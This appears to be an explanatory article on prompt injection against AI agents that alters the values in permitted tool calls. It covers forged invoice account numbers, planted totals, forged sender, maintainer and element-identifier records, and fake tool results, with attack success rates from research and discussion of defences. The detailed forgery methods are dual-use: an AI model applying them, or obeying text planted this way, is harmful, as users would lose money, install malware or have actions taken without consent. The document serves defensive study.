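# Prompt injection that changes the values in an AI agent's permitted actions

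## Background: tool calls, prompt injection and trust rules

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can read a mailbox, open a file, book a room or move money on a user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone with no access to the agent plants text where the agent will read it, causing the agent to do something its user did not want. Most research concerns planted commands. In another version, value substitution, the agent takes the steps the user intended, but the attacker has chosen a value in one of them, such as the account number in a bank transfer. Security researchers also call this a data-flow attack, parameter poisoning or parameter manipulation.

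### How an agent uses tools

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent software keeps a context, the text that it sends to the model at every turn. The context starts with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the tools and sets ground rules, followed by the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which names one tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

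Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), whose *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* deals with value substitution directly, write the choice made at step $t$ as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, C, H_t), \qquad a_t = (g_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $T$ is the user's task, $C$ describes the tools, $H_t$ records earlier calls and their results, $g_t$ is the tool the model picks, and $\theta_t$ is the set of arguments it fills in. The model picks the tool and the arguments together from the same context, and $H_t$ contains a lot of text that other people wrote.

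Tool results usually mix trusted and untrusted data. A mail tool, for example, might return an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body for each message. The mail service fills in the identifier and sender, while whoever wrote the message supplies the subject and body. Choi and colleagues therefore count the first two fields as trusted and the last two as untrusted. All four reach the model as one block of text, separated by quotation marks, colons and braces. An ordinary program reads that punctuation by fixed rules, but a language model reads it as more text, and nothing guarantees that it will keep the fields separate. This is why an attacker can sometimes forge a sender from inside a message body.

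An agent also combines inputs of different trust levels in a single context. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 78 papers for *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, class system and user prompts as trusted and tool results as untrusted. They class retrieval databases and training data as partly trusted, because most work assumes these are sound but some attacks go through them.

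### Instruction injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's own prompt. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), where the attacker plants text in a web page, email or document that the agent later retrieves for an innocent user. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he traces the weakness to developers joining trusted prompts and untrusted text into one stream, and adds that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another.

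The familiar form of the indirect attack is instruction injection, in which the agent obeys outside text as if it were a command from the user. A typical case is an email that tells the agent to drop what it is doing and forward confidential messages to the sender. Choi and colleagues give a compact definition. Let $I$ be the legitimate instructions, $D_T$ and $D_U$ the trusted and untrusted data, and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\|$ meaning "with this text embedded". Instruction injection has succeeded when

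$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In words, the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text had been part of its instructions.

*SecPO* (2026), a method for training models to resist prompt injection, uses the usual definition of the attack, in which an attacker "injects instructions into data" to get the attacker's own task carried out. It excludes attacks that contain no instruction, so a model could resist every attack the definition covers and still pay the wrong person.

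### The Acme invoice

Suppose a user types "pay the Acme invoice", and the invoice is a file. The request includes neither the amount nor the account number, so the agent has to get both from the file and call a transfer tool with them. The table compares three runs of this task, with invented sums.

| | Honest run | Instruction injection | Value substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "pay the Acme invoice" | "pay the Acme invoice" | "pay the Acme invoice" |
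| Contents of the file | A bill for $1,200 and Acme's account number | The same bill, plus a planted message that poses as the user and orders a $5,000 payment to the attacker | A bill for $1,200 and the attacker's account number |
| Tool calls | Read the file; transfer $1,200 to Acme | Read the file; transfer $5,000 to the attacker; transfer $1,200 to Acme | Read the file; transfer $1,200 to the attacker |
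| Steps compared with the request | As the user wanted | One transfer the user never asked for | As the user wanted |

Value substitution is an attack that changes a value used in one of the agent's steps but leaves the steps themselves as the user intended. In the right-hand column, the agent reads the right file, finds the account number field, copies the number correctly and calls the right tool, all without disobeying anyone. In the notation above, the attack can work even when the model correctly treats $D_A$ as the contents of an invoice and not as part of $I$.

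Girrens and Wang (2026) use a similar Acme invoice as the main example for *SPA*, a design for agents that keep information from one request to the next. The invoice contains both a planted command and a false account. The command works only if the model that decides the steps reads the invoice, but the false account can corrupt the payment even when the sequence of actions is correct. The false account can also affect a later request, as in their example, where the agent stores the invoice on Monday and the user asks for the payment on Tuesday.

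Value substitution can also involve a command. An attacker could plant a sentence telling the model to report a different account number when it extracts the payment details. The model would be obeying an injected instruction, but the result would still match the right-hand column: the planned steps with one wrong value. The two terms therefore overlap, since one names a means and the other an outcome. Value substitution is hard to defend against because the command is optional, so a defence that removes every command still leaves the false number in the file.

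The attacker gets this opening because the user left part of the request to outside content. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test that rewrites its attacks to suit the agent, sorts requests by how much they leave open in this way. A fully specified request names the action and every argument, such as a change of address with the new address written out. A "param-open" request names the action but leaves an amount or a recipient to be read from a file, as in a request to pay the bill in a named document. An "action-open" request leaves the action open too, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Paying the Acme invoice is param-open because the file is supposed to determine the account. The agent takes the account from the file in both the honest run and the fraudulent one.

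The user's task limits the harm an attacker can do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen under a plan fixed in advance, lists what the plan must contain for each attack to work. A fraudulent transfer requires a plan that already includes a transfer. Data theft requires a plan with a reading step followed by a sending step, and the attacker has to corrupt both. A user who only asks for a summary of the Acme invoice therefore cannot lose money through a fraudulent transfer. The limit gives little protection to someone who uses an agent to pay bills, because those plans include transfers.

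These attacks can target access as well as money. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes an attack on an agent asked to add a colleague to a software project. The attacker registers a username that starts with the same letters as the colleague's, so it appears in the agent's search, and then manipulates the model that picks the match. The agent performs the planned step but gives the attacker access instead of the colleague.

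*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, a 2026 paper on agents whose approved plans contain if-then branches, defines data-flow integrity more broadly. Under its definition, untrusted data must not set the security-critical parameters of an action or decide which approved branch the agent takes. If the user had said "pay the Acme invoice, and add the late fee if it is overdue", a false due date would make the agent add the fee without changing the account or the bill itself.

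### Two ideas for defence: splitting the model and marking the data

Willison proposed the split in April 2023 under the name Dual LLM. A planner model sees the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot call tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's results without reading them. For the Acme request, it would plan to open the file, have the quarantined model extract the amount and account, and transfer that amount to that account. A command planted in the file then cannot add a transfer, but it could still change the account number, because the quarantined model extracts that number from the attacker's text. Willison credits this objection to the Google DeepMind researchers behind a later system called CaMeL. Their example is a request to send Bob a document when Bob's email address is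 in the meeting notes, where anyone who can tamper with the notes can redirect the document. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues had raised the same concern in 2024 in *AgentDojo*, with the example of a hotel listing that alters one tool result to get the hotel recommended, without hijacking anything else.

Labeling data by trust addresses the part that the split leaves open. The system labels each value with how far its sources are trusted, keeps the label attached as the agent uses the value, and checks it against a rule before a sensitive tool runs. In Willison's example of CaMeL's version, the agent may send an email without asking if the recipient's address is trusted; otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve it. By the same rule, the account number from the Acme invoice is untrusted because it came from a file that a stranger may have written, so the system stops the transfer.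 But Acme's real account number came from the same file, so a rule based only on where a value came from will treat it and the attacker's number alike.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in most of this work is an outsider with ordinary access. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), any email sender, web-page author or collaborator on a shared document can plant text that an agent will later read. Wang, Ma and colleagues add reviews and transaction notes to the list, and invoices belong on it too, since anybody can send one. *Render Before Reading* also treats documents supplied by the user as untrusted, because their history is generally impossible to verify. That rule is sensible for invoices, because a user who saved the file personally may still not know who typed the account number.

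Wang, Ma and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot change the user's request, the system's instructions, the tools or the protected records. Protected records are data that only authorised people can edit, such as a bank's list of saved payees. In their opening example, the payee record stays intact, but the agent takes the destination account from another source and sends the money to the attacker.

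Papers differ on what the attacker knows and controls. Wang, Ma and colleagues let the attacker know the user's task and the published tool descriptions. Ma and colleagues assume less. Their attacker does not know what any particular user will ask, plants a single text that has to work across many requests, and finds out only about the attempts that succeed, as a thief who swaps an account number sees only the payments that arrive. Girrens and Wang assume much more and let the attacker control some of the agent's tools outright. The weaker attacker fits the Acme invoice, because sending a plausible bill requires no knowledge of the agent.

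### AgentDojo and the two measures

Experiments in this field mostly report two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. The two need to be read together, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. For value substitution, Wang, Ma and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the agent executes a tool call containing the value the attacker intended.

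Many of these experiments build on AgentDojo, a simulated test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs released in 2024. It has four settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking), each with working tools and made-up data. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave 629 security cases. One banking task asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, much like the Acme example. After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated environment to see, for example, whether the money moved. The designers avoided using another language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

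The benchmark has since grown to 949 pairs in version 1.2.1 (*SecOPD*, 2026), with all of the growth in the workspace setting. Some of it came from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy listed in the US government's data catalogue. That copy fixed bugs, dropped weak tasks and added attacker goals that involve stealing data in bulk.

An attack success rate depends heavily on the attack. In 2024 the benchmark's standard attack, a planted message that poses as the user and asks for a different task first, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases, at a benign utility of 69%. In 2026 Ma and colleagues ran the same attack against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases. That low rate does not show that the problem has gone away, because success also depends on where the text is planted. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*,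 Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical text placed either in a tool's output or in its description. The attack succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description; GPT-4.1 showed the reverse, 54.9% and 6.8%. Small failure rates also matter because an attacker looks for the cases that get through, which is why Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

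AgentDojo is also a limited test of value substitution, because its standard attack gives the attacker's goal to the agent as an instruction, usually for something the user never requested. A model can learn to ignore such instructions and have an attack success rate close to zero, even though no one has tested whether it would copy a false account number from an invoice. Choi and colleagues and Wang, Ma and colleagues both had to add their own attacks to the benchmark to test this.

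## How a false value reaches a permitted tool call

Between the moment an attacker types an account number into an invoice and the moment a bank sends money to it, the number passes through several pieces of software and at least one language model. Wang, Ma and colleagues write the path as a chain:

$$r \longrightarrow E \longrightarrow f \longrightarrow \theta$$

Here $r$ is a region of a source, such as one line of the invoice. $E$ is the evidence that the agent takes from that region, $f$ is the fact that the evidence supports (for instance, that Acme's account number is 4471), and $\theta$ is the argument the agent fills in. A chain can contain several facts, because the agent may have to infer one from another. In the simplest attack, the attacker controls only $r$, and the rest of the chain works as designed.

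### The path, step by step

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an agent that splits its work between a planner model and a quarantined model. Suppose this agent receives the request "pay the Acme invoice".

The planner first calls a tool that opens the file. The attacker controls the file's contents but cannot change which tool runs or which file the user meant. If the agent has to search for its source, the attacker can also influence which source it finds. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, an agent looking for a program's installation instructions fetches them from a fake repository.

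The software then puts the file's contents in a separate table and gives the planner a numbered placeholder for them. To extract values, the planner sends the placeholder to the quarantined model with a list of the fields it wants, here an amount and an account, and the type of each. The attacker cannot add a field to that list, but the account field accepts any account number, including the attacker's.

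Some tasks also need a selection or a calculation, such as picking the latest of three invoices or halving a bill. An attacker can change only the input numbers if ordinary code does the arithmetic, but if a language model does it, planted text can also affect how the model does the calculation.

The planner writes a placeholder for the account in the transfer call, and the software replaces it with the stored value. The attacker cannot influence which placeholder goes into which argument. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and writes the value itself. Kim and colleagues point out that every part of the model's input can then influence its output to some extent, which makes it hard to tell where a value came from.

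The policy check comes next. Kim and colleagues' software raises an alert when a placeholder appears in an operation that the quarantined model may not perform itself, such as a bank transfer. The alert shows the user the raw value, its source and the argument it is about to enter. The attacker cannot alter this rule, but the alert for a false account number looks the same as one for an honest payment, because both show a number that came from the Acme invoice. The user can also choose to always trust a source, and the software then treats later data with the same source details as trusted. The system's rules then allow data to pass from the invoice to the account argument, which makes this a policy-permitted flow. Some designs have no such check. According to Girrens and Wang, an earlier system called f-secure keeps untrusted results away from the planner but does not check the integrity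 of the arguments in every call.

At execution, the bank's software receives a well-formed request with the user's credentials. Nothing in the request shows that a stranger chose the account.

### A false fact stated plainly

The simplest way to use this path is to write a false account number on the invoice and leave the other details, such as the supplier's name, amount and due date, genuine. The model extracts the false number accurately, so a model that read documents more carefully would only copy it more reliably.

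Wang, Ma and colleagues measured how often undefended agents use an attacker's value. They extended AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases, each running the same user task once with clean data and once with attacker-controlled content. The attacker's value reached an executed call in 93.06% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% with GPT-4o. Under attack, the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 90.28% to 3.47% with Qwen and from 81.94% to 27.78% with GPT-4o. Value substitution would be expected to cause this fall, because the step that carries the attacker's value is the step the user needed.

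The measure counts any attacker-controlled content that puts the attacker's intended value into a call, so it does not separate plainly stated facts from text that argues for them. The models are also much weaker than the strongest of 2026. Still, it is hard to see why a stronger model would reject a plausible account number on a plausible invoice.

### A correction that changes a calculation

Sometimes the agent calculates a value from the attacker's number, so that number never appears in the tool call. Wang, Li and colleagues include an example, which they call parameter manipulation, in AgentPI, a benchmark of 200 attacks on tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. The user asks the agent to split a recent "Team Dinner" transaction by transferring half the total to a colleague, and the attacker plants a false correction to the total. The agent chooses the right tool and the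 right colleague but calculates the amount from the false total.

In a hypothetical example, a $180 dinner should lead to a $90 transfer, but if the planted correction puts the total at $1,800, the agent sends $900. A search for copied text would not connect the two, because the attacker wrote 1,800 and the call contains 900. In the notation above, the attacker changed an intermediate fact in the chain, the dinner's total.

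This attack leaves more of a trace than the false account number, because the original total is still there. The model must choose between the two totals, and choosing the corrected one is often reasonable, since honest people also correct their records. The attacker's reward is also less certain, because the money goes to the colleague and an outsider would cause a loss without gaining anything.

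### An extra record in a list

Many requests ask the agent to add up a list or find the largest item in it. Suppose a user asks an agent to reimburse a contractor for all the receipts in a shared folder. Anyone who can put a receipt in the folder can raise the payment, even though the agent adds up the receipts correctly.

Wang, Li and colleagues describe a related attack on ranking, which they call reasoning corruption. The user asks the agent to find the client who sent the single highest payment and give that client a rebate. The planted text claims that the earlier data is corrupt and names the attacker's choice as the highest payer, without adding a payment. A few lines of code comparing the amounts would defeat this attack, because the code would ignore the claim. Code would not help with the extra receipt, because it is a real entry in the list being added up.

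The cost to the attacker depends on the list. An attacker can add a row to a shared spreadsheet for free, but to become the highest payer in a bank's own records they have to send the money, and they lose money if the rebate is smaller than the payment.

Planted text can also influence an agent's choice without stating a false figure. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* discusses sellers who steer a search engine with exaggerated praise for their own products, and asks whether this counts as prompt injection, since ordinary biased writing looks the same. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment manipulation" for content that steers an agent's decision without an explicit instruction. If the text only changes which genuine record the agent picks, the value is still genuine, so the attack is harder to catch by labelling values.

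### The wrong field from the quarantined model

An invoice can contain several similar-looking numbers, such as an account for payments, another for refunds, and a customer number. The attacker tries to get the quarantined model to return the wrong one. A line that describes the attacker's account as Acme's new payment account might be enough. A planted command to report that account can also work, even though the quarantined model has no tools, because the model only has to put a different string in a field.

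Kim and colleagues assume that everything the quarantined model read may have shaped its answer, so they attach all of those sources to the answer. The record therefore lists the Acme invoice whether the extraction was right or wrong.

Injected instructions seem to work better when they ask for a small change to the task than when they abandon it. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes, which put the workshop at 10 a.m. in Room 3. The attacker appends an instruction to write the same announcement with an 11 a.m. start. The attacker can add text but cannot edit the notes, so the agent still sees the true time, and the attack works only if the agent follows the instruction. A false number on an invoice can work without the agent following any injected instruction.

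Gong and colleagues compared attacks that ask for an incorrect version of a legitimate answer with attacks that pursue one fixed goal, using seven models and allowing three attempts per case. Asking for an incorrect version worked more often with every model. On language tasks such as summarising, the difference ranged from 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. The researchers had suspected that a model might reject obvious departures from the task but accept changes that look relevant to it. The results fit this, though they do not show what the models were responding to.

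### Why the attack needs no command

The user has already told the agent to take the account from the invoice, so the attacker only has to supply a false one. Kim and colleagues call this data injection. The attacker provides information, not instructions, and the agent uses it while trying to help the user.

They divide data injection into two kinds. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data influences a tool argument or the agent's final answer. For example, a user asks for a summary of the news by email, and an attacker's article puts a phishing link into the email body. In an unsafe control flow, untrusted data decides what the agent does next because the user's request calls for that. For example, a user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the guide installs malware. In prompt injection the attacker turns the data into instructions, whereas here the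 agent does so to carry out the user's request.

All four routes above end in an unsafe data flow. This includes the route where the quarantined model follows a planted instruction, because the result is still a wrong value in a planned call. The installation guide is a borderline case of value substitution because the user asked the agent to follow the guide but didn't specify which steps to take.

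The finished call looks normal for much the same reason. Wang, Li and colleagues observe that the call is valid in its syntax and procedure. They argue that the usual description of prompt injection, in which data acts as a command, is incomplete, because untrusted data becomes trusted when the agent copies it into an argument. Someone who compared the call with the user's request would find no conflict, since the request never mentioned an account. They could detect the fraud only if they knew Acme's real account number, which is in neither the request nor the forged invoice.

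### Deflecting an action or adding one

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between attackers' goals in *METAPI*. Their toolkit, MetaPI, turns ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt injection tests. It separates action deflection, which redirects a change the agent would make anyway, from action injection, which adds a new one.

In their running example, a user asks an agent to request dinner money from friends who have not paid. The user's note lists Jamie's share as $31. Another friend, Stephen, has already paid and can edit the text attached to his payment, which the agent reads to see who still owes money. He could plant text there to make the agent request $300 from Jamie (deflection) or send him the user's password for the payment app (injection). Of the 183 attacks that MetaPI generated from three benchmarks, 104 were deflections. On AppWorld, a benchmark of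 everyday apps, 36 of the 51 attacks were deflections, and these succeeded more often than the injections.

MetaPI leaves out some attacks that count as value substitution. Under its rule, people whose content the task relies on may decide what is theirs to decide. It therefore treats a biller raising the amount on its own bill as ordinary data manipulation, but an unrelated email that gets the agent to pay the higher amount as an attack. The rule is reasonable because someone who agrees to pay a bill has accepted the biller's figure, and can complain if it is inflated.

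In the Acme example, the rule would excuse Acme for overcharging but not a stranger who sends a bill in Acme's name, because the stranger has no right to choose Acme's account. However, the two files can look the same, and an agent reading an invoice, unlike the designer of a benchmark, usually does not know who wrote it.

### What limits the harm

Taking tools away from an agent does little against these attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that looks for the cause of each tool call, distinguishes attackers whose goals need extra tools from those whose goals need only the tools the user's task already uses. A task to summarise something and publish it, for example, already uses the tools an attacker needs to publish their own message.

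The plan does set a limit, provided that the planner fixes it before the agent reads anything untrusted. Let $O$ be the set of arguments that the plan leaves open until run time, and let $D_k$ be the set of values that the tool accepts for open argument $k$. The outcomes an attacker can reach lie within

$$\prod_{k \in O} D_k$$

which is every combination of accepted values for the open arguments, with the tools and the other arguments held constant. If no argument is open, there is only one outcome. The true range is often smaller, since the attacker may control the source of only some of the open arguments.

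How much an attacker can do then depends on how many values each argument accepts. An attacker can do very little with an argument that picks one of three meeting rooms. An account argument accepts any valid account, and a shell command, a line of text that the computer executes, can do almost anything the user can. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, all of Wang, Xiang and colleagues' attacks target the single tool that runs shell commands. With a tool like that, changing an argument is almost the same as adding an action.

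The limit is also weaker when a request doesn't fix the number of actions. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay every invoice in a folder, an attacker can add a transfer by adding a file. It also weakens when an agent reads each result before choosing its next call, because without a fixed plan, no fixed set $O$ bounds the harm.

Suppose the true bill in the Acme request is $1,200 and the bank allows transfers of up to $10,000. The table compares the original request with one in which the user names Acme's real account.

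| | "Pay the Acme invoice" | "Pay the Acme invoice to account 4471" |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One transfer | One transfer |
| Account | Open: any valid account | Fixed by the user |
| Amount | Open: up to $10,000 | Open: up to $10,000 |
| Worst case | The attacker receives $10,000 | Acme receives $10,000, which is $8,800 too much |

Both requests are "param-open" in Ma and colleagues' terms, because the agent still has to read the amount from the file, but they carry very different risks. Naming the account in the request determines who receives the money, though it does not reduce the sum that can leave the user's bank. An outsider can no longer profit, and the user can ask Acme for a refund. The account is an authority-bearing argument, one that decides whom or what an action reaches, and fixing it in the request prevents the theft even though the amount stays open.

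The user could also specify the exact amount, but looking up both the account and the amount is most of the agent's work. Setting a limit takes less effort. If the user adds "up to $1,500", and the software enforces this instead of leaving it to the model, the largest possible overpayment to Acme falls from $8,800 to $300. The limit helps less if the user doesn't name the account, because the attacker can still take the $1,500.

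Naming the account in the request also protects users only if they got the number from somewhere other than the invoice. If they copy it from a forged invoice, the request will contain the attacker's account, and the agent will treat it as the user's own choice.

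## Forged sender names, identifiers and tool records

A user might tell an agent to pay a bill only if it came from Acme's billing address. An attacker who cannot change the sender field can still write an email whose body contains what looks like a second email, sent from Acme's address. If the model treats the second email as real, the attacker's bill will meet the user's condition. Choi and colleagues named this kind of attack "agent data injection" in July 2026.

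### What the attacker's text passes for

Besides the sender and identifier of an email, Choi and colleagues count as trusted anything else that the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the address of a web page, the name of the tool that ran, and field names like "sender" and "body". In the notation introduced earlier, agent data injection has succeeded when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

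The left side is the same as in the formula for instruction injection, but the right side puts the attacker's text $D_A$ in the trusted data $D_T$ instead of in the instructions $I$. The model therefore continues the user's task but relies on a false sender, identifier or record.

A false account number typed on an invoice fits neither formula, because the model correctly reads it as ordinary text from a file. Choi and colleagues likewise distinguish their attack from CVs with hidden, made-up experience, which a screening model reads as ordinary CV text. Kim and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, use the similar term "data injection" more broadly to include these cases.

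A forged sender is easier to catch than a false account number, because the mail service still has a record of the real sender that ordinary code could look up.

### Why escaping does not settle the matter

Software separates pieces of data with delimiters, such as quotation marks, braces and line breaks. In an agent's context, delimiters separate tool calls, records such as emails, and the fields inside each record. An attacker can imitate any of these boundaries.

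SQL injection works only if the attacker gets exactly the right character past the parser, the part of a program that reads delimiters by fixed rules. The standard defense is to escape outside input by putting a backslash before each quotation mark, so the parser reads the mark as plain text. But a language model can still mistake an escaped quotation mark for the edge of a field.

Choi and colleagues tested how closely forged records must imitate real ones by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 forgeries in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Forgeries with escaped quotation marks, as a properly written tool would pass them on, succeeded in 41.8% of cases. Those with curly quotation marks succeeded in 43.3% of cases, and those with dollar signs in place of quotation marks succeeded in 38.8%, although no JSON parser would accept the dollar signs. Completeness mattered much more than the choice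 of characters. Across six models, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose fake fields that did not form a valid record.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They studied roles, the labels that mark text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. They placed identical passages under each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In four open models, the classifier still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, so the models' internal representation of the role depended mostly on how the text sounded.

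Simply stating who wrote the text also had an effect. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time but changing the text around it, for example by claiming that the user had written what followed. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% of those where it registered most. These tests cover roles, not the fields of a record, and the classifier results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The results suggest why a fake sender field works, but do not show that the same mechanism is responsible.

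*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) studies software that builds prompts by filling in templates. In 16 scenarios, commercial models received forged role markers as ordinary text, without the special codes that a model's own software uses to mark a change of speaker. The models still reacted to how the markers looked. The paper predicts a larger effect in locally run systems that convert a surviving marker into the real code.

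Warning the model does not solve the problem either. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) examines messages that arrive with a statement of who sent them. When the system prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that incoming content was untrusted, Claude failed to refuse in 13% of cases. This rose to 52% when the message carried a realistic forged statement of origin. According to the paper, this happens because the statement is part of the message, so anyone who can write the message can write the statement too.

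### Three attacks on real products

The first attack forged an element identifier. A web agent's software usually gives the model a simplified list of what is on a page, numbering each button, link and piece of text. The software keeps a private map from each number to the real element. When the model outputs a command to click a number, the software clicks the matching element.

Choi and colleagues posted a product review on a test shopping page. The review contained a line that imitated an entry in the agent's list of page elements. The line described a "Read More" button but gave it the number that belonged to "Buy Now". When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent clicked that number to read the rest and placed an order. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, an open-source agent. All three numbered elements in order, so an attacker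 could work out the right number in advance. Antigravity also used screen coordinates, and forged coordinates worked there too.

The number in the click was genuine because the agent's own software had issued it, but the label next to it was false. A check that the identifier exists would therefore pass. Asking only for a summary ruled out a fraudulent transfer in the Acme invoice case, but it did not prevent a purchase here, because a click can trigger the action of any element on the page.

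In the second attack, the researchers forged the author of a comment. Developers discuss software faults on GitHub, a code-hosting site, where a project's maintainers often post the fix. Because strangers can also comment, a developer might sensibly ask an agent to apply only the maintainer's fix. The tool that fetches the discussion returns each author's name and role, which the coding agents in the study generally used to reject commands from unknown users. The attacker's comment contained text that looked like a separate comment, in which a maintainer recommended installing a malicious package. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all attributed the recommendation to the maintainer. The installation command ran on the developer's machine after the developer approved it.

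The developer's precaution did not help because the agent applied it to a forged name. The forgery worked with both tools that the agents use to read GitHub. One can return plain text with no quotation marks or braces, and in that case the attacker imitated the bold type and line breaks.

The third attack forged the record of a code review. On GitHub, an outside contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which consists of a written description and the changed code. The researchers asked an agent to review a pull request and merge it if it looked good. An agent normally calls one tool to read the description and then another to fetch the code. The attacker's description imitated the end of the first tool's result, then a call to the second tool, then a result showing a harmless-looking change. The same three coding agents took the code as already fetched, reviewed the harmless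 change and moved to merge the real one, which contained a malicious script. The developer again had to approve the final step, but nothing in the agent's account of its work indicated a problem.

This attack falls slightly outside value substitution. The agent merged the pull request the user had named, so no argument was wrong, but it skipped a step the user wanted. A fixed plan that always fetches the code before merging would restore that step.

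Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in how models treat their own reasoning. They hid a command to upload a secret file in a web page, and most models obeyed it in 0% to 2% of attempts. When they added text that justified the upload in the style of the model's own reasoning, every model obeyed in 56% to 70% of attempts. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, rewriting the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping the same argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. A forged tool record also exploits a model's trust in its own history, but Choi and colleagues did not test whether style has the same effect there.

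They also demonstrated milder forgeries on assistants. ChatGPT and Claude, connected to an email account, named the wrong sender for a message that contained a fake email. On the workplace chat service Slack, an ordinary member posted a message containing a fake one from the channel's administrator, and Claude Code's summary attributed the fake message to the administrator. These attacks change only what the assistant tells the user, but the user may act on it.

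### What the attacker needs to know, and how the vendors responded

The attacker has to know roughly how the agent lays out its data. Formats built on the user's own machine are easy to learn, because the attacker can run the same agent, read its source code or watch its traffic. The layout of tool calls in the model's context is harder to find because the vendor's servers build it. Choi and colleagues used jailbreak prompts to make the models reveal it.

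In The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), Woohyuk Choi says that this worked with varying effort against GPT, Claude and Gemini. He adds that a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever model is easier to break. Keeping the format secret would be a weak defence anyway, because an imitation does not have to match the real delimiters exactly.

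The researchers reported all the vulnerabilities to the vendors before submitting the paper. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. No one had publicly reported any use of the attack outside a demonstration.

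OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the click attack because it gives each element a random identifier at run time, so the attacker could not know which identifier to put in the review. The other three agents number elements in sequence, but their developers could switch to random identifiers with little effort. The result covers only the click attack, and random identifiers would not stop a forged author name.

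### How often models are fooled

Choi and colleagues also measured the weakness in models running without an agent. Of the 157 test cases in their benchmark, 112 use JSON records of calendar events, stored files, emails, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. Most of these records came from real services, with personal details removed. The other 45 cases use made-up web pages in Nanobrowser's format. The questions are simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there are, and an attack succeeds if the model answers with the attacker's data.

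| Model | Version date | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not stated | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and 97.8% to 100% of the web questions correctly. The two columns measure somewhat different things because the JSON attacks used escaped quotation marks, while the web attacks could use the exact delimiters, which real web agents do not escape. The web attack success rates are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests they come from few attacks, perhaps only 15. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is large enough to be meaningful despite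 this, but smaller gaps may not be.

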